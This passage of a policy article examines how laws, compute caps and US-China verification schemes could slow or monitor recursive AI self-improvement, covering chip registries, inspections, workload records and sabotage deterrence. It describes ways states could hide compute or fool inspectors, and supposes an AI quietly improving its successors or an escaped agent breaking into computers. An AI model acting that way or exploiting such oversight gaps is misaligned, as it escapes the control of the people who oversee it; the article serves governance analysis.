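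New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, so the act should cover internal use similarly when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Hot Air.

The European Union's AI Act is less suited to this purpose because its duties for general-purpose models depend mainly on selling or supplying them in the EU. Its preamble exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that stays inside the company and only helps to build other models could therefore fall outside the Act. Once a developer supplies a model in the EU, it must also consider risks that arise during that model's development.

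Even a law that covers internal use can produce paperwork without restraining developers. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 in addition to its own safety policy. He suspects a company that wanted to satisfy a reporting rule only on paper could easily do so.

A federal law could also override the state laws. In October, according to Tech Trenches, a leaked bill that Anthropic had been promoting would have replaced state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An AI that was quietly improving its successors would rarely pose a risk that imminent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found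 a similar imbalance in a proposal from OpenAI, which gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure dangerous capabilities.

Amodei now says a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules.

### Bans, compute caps and permission to proceed

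Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, according to Common Dreams (2026). It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

The pause could stop a self-improvement loop directly if it covered research inside companies. The permanent ban would be harder to apply, because current models already outperform people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others, so regulators would have to decide which tasks count. Casar describes the target as "AI too powerful for humans to control", which is a different test, since people could lose control of a system that was worse than they are at many things. The ban would also allow self-improvement until a system reached the prohibited level.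 If regulators tested a system every two months and its abilities doubled every month, its abilities could quadruple before regulators noticed.

Lifland would cap the compute that companies may use for AI research. Regulators could enforce a cap by measuring compute, which is easier than judging whether a model is safe. The cap would have to cover all of a company's models, because when OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models in August, other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. It would also have to fall over time, because if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap would allow three times as much effective research each year as the year before.

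Amodei prefers to let an agency block models whose safeguards are too weak for their capabilities. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can yet reliably predict a model's dangers, so companies might continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Lifland still supports giving an agency this power because he trusts the companies' judgement even less.

The effect of this power would depend on who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although outside testers could not determine whether it was safe. An agency would have had to stop that release if OpenAI had been required to prove the model safe, but could not have stopped it if the agency had been required to prove the model dangerous.

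### Incumbents and regulators

Several critics think a law of this kind would protect the companies that ask for it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI start-up Argil, argues in remarks reported by Freedom Bunker that when rules are made for laboratories with large legal teams, the incumbents write them and shut out newcomers. Tech Trenches adds that testing, evaluators and waiting periods cost a challenger about as much as they cost Anthropic, which has far more money.

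How serious this is depends on where the law sets its threshold. Amodei's proposal would not make a company well below the frontier wait. But Hot Air quotes a critic who says that Anthropic circulated sample legislation with a threshold of 10^25 operations, about 1% of what today's frontier models use. That threshold would cover many companies that are far from a dangerous loop. Anthropic's June legislative framework instead combined a capability test with revenue and spending thresholds, which would exempt most small companies.

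Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them, since the October draft is the only federal bill he has seen the company support. He suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to take a public position on it. The company's answer would be better evidence than the essay or the leaked draft of whether it would fight for the proposals.

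Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does ask for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns against overly broad regulatory power. A fixed waiting period leaves officials less discretion than a power to block models, because the same number of days applies to everyone, but the power to lengthen it "substantially" restores much of that discretion. Lawmakers could set a maximum length, require the agency to publish its reasons and let companies appeal to a court.

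### Foreign rivals and the time left

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Hot Air points out that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. But Astra was then two months old, and public tests tend to understate the gap between open models and the best closed ones. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. It concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

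The modelled delays are shorter than that lead, but not by much. If a 60-day wait delayed American developers by about four months and China kept its pace, two or three months of the lead would remain. An agency could eliminate the rest by doubling the wait. Amodei therefore wants to combine the speed limit with tighter controls on chips, chip-making equipment and remote access to data centres.

Other critics think the wait is far too short. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Lifland believes making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, much longer than any lead over China. He therefore regards a domestic law as a first step towards an international one.

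When a law takes effect may matter as much as the length of the waiting period. Lifland's estimates assume that the law takes effect in January 2027, but Congress has no bill to vote on. His group expects a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If that forecast is right and the law takes a year to pass, the first waiting period will begin when AI can already do all the research.

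## Whether states could agree to hold back, and check it

A national law can slow developers down only until foreign rivals catch up, which could take less than a year. A longer slowdown would need at least the United States and China to take part. The third step of Amodei's September plan is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, though he warns that compliance will be hard to verify.

### What an agreement must settle

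An agreement to hold back has to specify which activity it limits, what starts and ends the limit, who judges, and what happens after a breach. The clauses in this table are invented examples.

| Term | Possible clause | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Nobody may use a new frontier model to improve later models for 90 days | Inspectors must find out what staff did with the model |
| Trigger | The limit starts when a developer reaches twice its earlier pace | After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3 |
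| End | The limit ends when developers can show that their models are safe | Nobody has a reliable test for this |
| Judge | A commission decides, and each government has one vote | Either government can block a finding against itself |
| Response | If one side breaks the limit, the other may resume | This deters only if the breach comes to light early |

Most proposals limit the compute that goes into a training run. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) do the same in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). An ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a developer's safety argument. They consider the science of AI safety too undeveloped for that, so they limit the size of the run instead.

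In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the think tank IFP suggests a different limit. Once that research passed a threshold for severe risk, developers would move staff and chips to safety work or to serving customers. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. Inspectors would have to check how a company divides its staff and chips, which is harder than checking that it has switched its machines off.

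The two-developer game gives a rough idea of how reliable the checks must be. Suppose two governments each think losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), and the only penalty for cheating is that the other side starts racing too. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.475 to each. Cheating is worth 0.70 if nobody notices and 0.35 if the other side finds out in time to race. Inspectors therefore need to catch at least 64% of violations in time to make cheating no better than keeping the agreement. At e = 0.8, they need to catch only 46%.

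An imperfect system could meet either standard, but detecting cheating "in time" would mean detecting it quickly. If a secret loop ran at five times the usual pace, a six-week delay in detecting it would give the cheat almost seven months of progress, which is about as long as the American lead over China.

### Why self-improvement is harder to see than a training run

A frontier training run is easy to notice because it occupies thousands of chips for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), covers only work on this scale. They don't claim their methods would detect anything smaller, because that would require more precise measurements and more intrusion into ordinary computing.

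A self-improvement loop includes large training runs, but much of the work between them is small-scale. Agents test ideas on small models, read the results and write code for the next test. An agent writing training code uses a chip in much the same way as an agent writing a customer's website. Both can run on the same general-purpose chips in the same private building, and a company will not readily show outsiders its code.

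Small experiments could also go undetected within an inspection's margin of error. Suppose inspectors can account for the work of a 100,000-chip data centre to within 2%. They could then miss the work of up to 2,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice, 2,000 of them could run about 70 experiments of 10^21 operations every day, each about a millionth the size of a current frontier training run.

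But a developer that wants to turn its discoveries into a new frontier model must still train that model. A limit on large training runs would restrict that step, though less reliably each year as better algorithms let smaller runs achieve more.

### Methods of checking

A **chip registry** records who owns each AI chip and where it is. Regular checks of serial numbers would reveal missing chips, and the total would give an upper bound on how much computing a country could do. The registry would not show what anyone used the chips for. A state could evade it by smuggling chips, making its own without reporting them, or renting capacity abroad. The US Commerce Department recently restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through foreign data centres, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

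Registering new American chips would be fairly easy because few companies design them, but someone would have to find the millions already sold. A registry that covered 99% of ten million chips would still miss 100,000. Export controls depend on similar records, and *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) concludes that the controls can delay the technology's spread but may not contain it permanently.

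**Data-centre inspections.** Inspectors can count the chips in a building, see how cables connect them and compare both with the owner's declaration. They can't tell by looking at a rack whether it is being used to serve customers or to test a new training method. A state can also delay their visit or do the forbidden work at a site it hasn't declared. Inspections need little new technology, but the state has to let the inspectors in. IFP expects that a reliable agreement made today would require large-scale inspections or shutting data centres down.

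Satellites, infrared sensors and electricity records can reveal a large data centre from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) finds that these methods are a useful start but cannot reliably detect violations in software or expose a state determined to hide its data centres. Such a state could build underground, generate its own power or spread its chips across many buildings.

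Inside a known data centre, power meters could help identify what kind of work the chips are doing, and devices on the cables could copy the data that chips exchange. Baker and colleagues favour such devices because engineers could add some of them to existing chips. Power use alone may not distinguish reinforcement learning from serving customers, because both produce large amounts of model output. An operator could also run useless calculations to disguise its pattern of power use. States already use satellites, but the devices for data centres still need development, and the most thorough ones would require redesigned hardware.

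**Workload records.** A developer could keep a sealed record of every job, and inspectors could rerun a random sample on computers that both sides trust. If the results matched and the recorded jobs added up to the data centre's expected output, the record would probably be complete. The developer could still cheat by writing code and data that passed these tests while doing something else, or by leaving out jobs small enough to fall within the margin of error. Neither the tests nor the trusted computers are ready.

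The records would also reveal trade secrets to anyone who read them. IFP describes a possible solution in which a trusted AI inspects the records, reports only whether a breach occurred, and then loses its memory of them. The two governments would first have to agree on an AI that neither could have trained to favour its own side. To check an agreement on self-improvement, the AI would also have to judge whether a job was safety or capability research, which experts can dispute even with full access.

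**Hardware that reports its own use.** Chips could record traces of the programs they run and sign the record, so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. According to Baker and colleagues, this would give inspectors the fullest view of what a chip has done. Some of the security features this requires are already common, but the features would have to withstand a state that owns the chips and can take them apart. China would also have to trust chips that American companies designed. Older, insecure chips might need replacing.

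**Interviews and whistleblowers.** Staff can tell inspectors what instruments can't measure, such as the purpose of an experiment. Scher and Thiergart rate human intelligence, which includes spies, leaks and interviews, as usable within a year. But a government can intimidate witnesses, and a small group can keep a secret. If each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95% among 300 people but only 18% among 20. AI that does research weakens this method because a secret programme needs fewer people.

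Baker and colleagues recommend combining methods in layers. If six independent layers each had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it 88% of the time. Three such layers would reach about 66%, just above the 64% that made cheating unprofitable at e = 1. But real layers can fail together, for example if a site is missing from every list. A state can also choose where to cheat, so a system that caught 95% of violations at declared sites and 30% at hidden ones would provide little more than 30% protection against a state that could build a hidden site.

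Experts differ in how hopeful they are about verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, studied five families of agreements and found that states could verify many agreements, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. IFP emphasises that none of the technical methods is mature and that barely 50 people in the world work on them, even by some optimistic counts. IFP's assessment of what exists today is compatible with the paper's finding about what states could build.

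IFP wants government and industry to pay for test hardware and to let teams compete to cheat on mock agreements undetected. A good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is very little for companies that spend hundreds of billions on data centres. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification tools could leak secrets or give too much power to whoever runs them, so an agreement would need to limit the inspectors too.

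### How much computing could stay hidden

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips would draw about 130 megawatts. Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to power a hidden site of that size without using the public grid. This estimate covers only what is physically possible, not whether anyone has built such a site or whether it would escape notice. Builders, suppliers and waste heat could all reveal it.

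At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the site would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in three months. That is around a third of the compute used to train today's frontier models, and three times the threshold at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. The site could match a current frontier training run in under ten months. If its owners had stolen a frontier model's weights, they could skip that run and use the chips for research from the first day.

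Newer chips would make the site easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the power needed would fall from 130 megawatts to about 20 in four years, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. For now, export rules slow China's move to newer chips. According to TechRadar, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, which computes about as fast as an H100.

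Even a slow hidden project could undo an agreement. If everyone else stopped, a project that started seven months behind and moved at half the usual pace would catch up in 14 months. The agreement would still have given safety researchers more time, but the hidden project would then take the lead.

### What two arms control treaties teach

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles and bases, inspected them, and watched each other destroy the weapons. By June 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles.

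The treaty had to deal with a factory that, like AI chips, could be used for both permitted and forbidden work. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors lived beside the factory and could X-ray large containers leaving it. They could tell the two missiles apart because they knew what physical difference to look for. An inspector of AI research would have no such difference to measure between a permitted experiment and a forbidden one.

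Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile from about 2008. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Detecting a suspected breach had not given the United States a way to end it, so an agreement on AI would need a response that both sides had settled in advance.

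The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and joined it, then expanded its secret weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

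Western governments learned the most about the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British specialists visited several sites in 1991 and left convinced that the programme was offensive, while their hosts insisted that it was defensive. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation, which had lasted almost two decades even though thousands of people had worked on the programme.

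AI research resembles biology more than missile production. Laboratories can use the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons, just as developers can use the same chips to serve customers or to improve AI. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would expose secrets without catching cheats. An AI agreement would face both objections, but frontier AI would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory, which can fit in a few rooms, because it still needs a very large number of chips.

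### A treaty

Researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025, designed around the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence too early. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a thousandth of what today's frontier models use. Owners would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. At the earlier rate, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit, while the hidden site with 100,000 chips would pass it in seven hours.

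The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient. With a limit on compute alone, better algorithms would make small runs steadily more dangerous. But the research restriction would be the hardest part for inspectors to check, since a researcher can develop an algorithm with a few chips and a whiteboard. The draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblower protections to check it.

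A narrower treaty could follow the statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The statement's signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, wanted a red line against any AI that could copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". They counted an AI building a new system of similar or greater ability as self-improvement.

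This red line would forbid the full loop but allow the partial one, so governments could adopt it without stopping what their developers do now. However, a developer could comply formally by having a manager approve runs without understanding them. To enforce it, inspectors would need to see how people decide whether to approve a run, and would probably have to work inside the companies, as embedded evaluators do.

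MIRI's draft would do far more than the Beijing line to stop self-improvement, but both governments would have to dismantle much of an industry they consider vital. They would give up little today under the Beijing line, but nobody could yet verify from outside that a developer had complied with it.

### The threat of sabotage

States might also restrain one another without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that no major power would let a rival take sole control of superintelligence. A state that feared this could hack the rival's training runs, damage its power supply or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. If every state expected such a response, none would try to get far ahead.

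Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and compare it to nuclear deterrence. They suggest that states make clear which projects they would attack, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. This kind of deterrence appeals to governments that don't trust each other, because it doesn't require a signed agreement or inspections.

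A government that plans to attack a rival's project before it reaches a full self-improvement loop still needs to know how close the project is, and such a loop has few outward signs. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival is close. An intelligence service raises the alarm in 90% of cases when the rival is close, and in 10% of cases when it isn't. Only about a third of its alarms will be correct. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually hit a project that was not close, and one that waited for certainty might act too late. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in 2025 that the threshold for attacking should therefore be set well before self-improvement takes off.

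Other critics, including analysts at RAND, argue that the theory differs from nuclear deterrence in important ways. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and each side can be sure that it could retaliate. A cyberattack on a training run may delay it only briefly, and copies of the weights may survive elsewhere. The victim may not know who was responsible, or may respond with a military attack. The threat of such attacks also gives every state a reason to hide its data centres, which would make an agreement harder to verify.

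Sabotage could still be a last resort for enforcing a treaty. MIRI's draft treaty would let its parties take protective action against a dangerous project, and a state that expects such action has less to gain by cheating. But without agreed limits and shared evidence, a mistaken attack could start the conflict that deterrence is meant to prevent.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have taken much smaller steps. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel to report AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that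 the White House calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence. Neither announcement mentions limits on training or self-improvement.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced AI models before release and for keeping AI under human control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

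China's account was vaguer. Its foreign ministry wrote that the two countries should keep AI under human control but named no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article also raises the question of whether an officer would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. A rule that people must control AI research would raise a similar question about whether someone would have to approve each experiment or only the whole project. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

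UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear in early December. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng, who lead the talks, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

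In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that for the channel to work, each country would first have to make its own companies report serious AI incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and probably assign technical staff to the task. They would likely use the channel if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other.

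Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one country mistook an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. It would not show whether either country was holding back, because a developer could close the full loop without any incident, and a state hiding a project would not report its accidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

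At a forum in Hong Kong, senior Chinese experts rejected calls from Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to slow development. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount," according to Free Press Journal. But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

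Gao's exception is close to the Beijing statement's red line and to Hyperdimensional's proposal to keep people in charge of AI research, so there may be more room for an agreement on human control than on speed. Gao and Xue do not speak for the Chinese government, though Xi has also called for human control. President Trump, who would have to sign for the United States, has said he is reluctant to add new guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead.

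IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. Gong Ke, another of the Chinese experts in Hong Kong, suggested starting with a common definition of an AI accident and a list of incidents that each side must report. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree there to Gong's list, or to a joint test of power meters on a small group of chips, without slowing either country's research.
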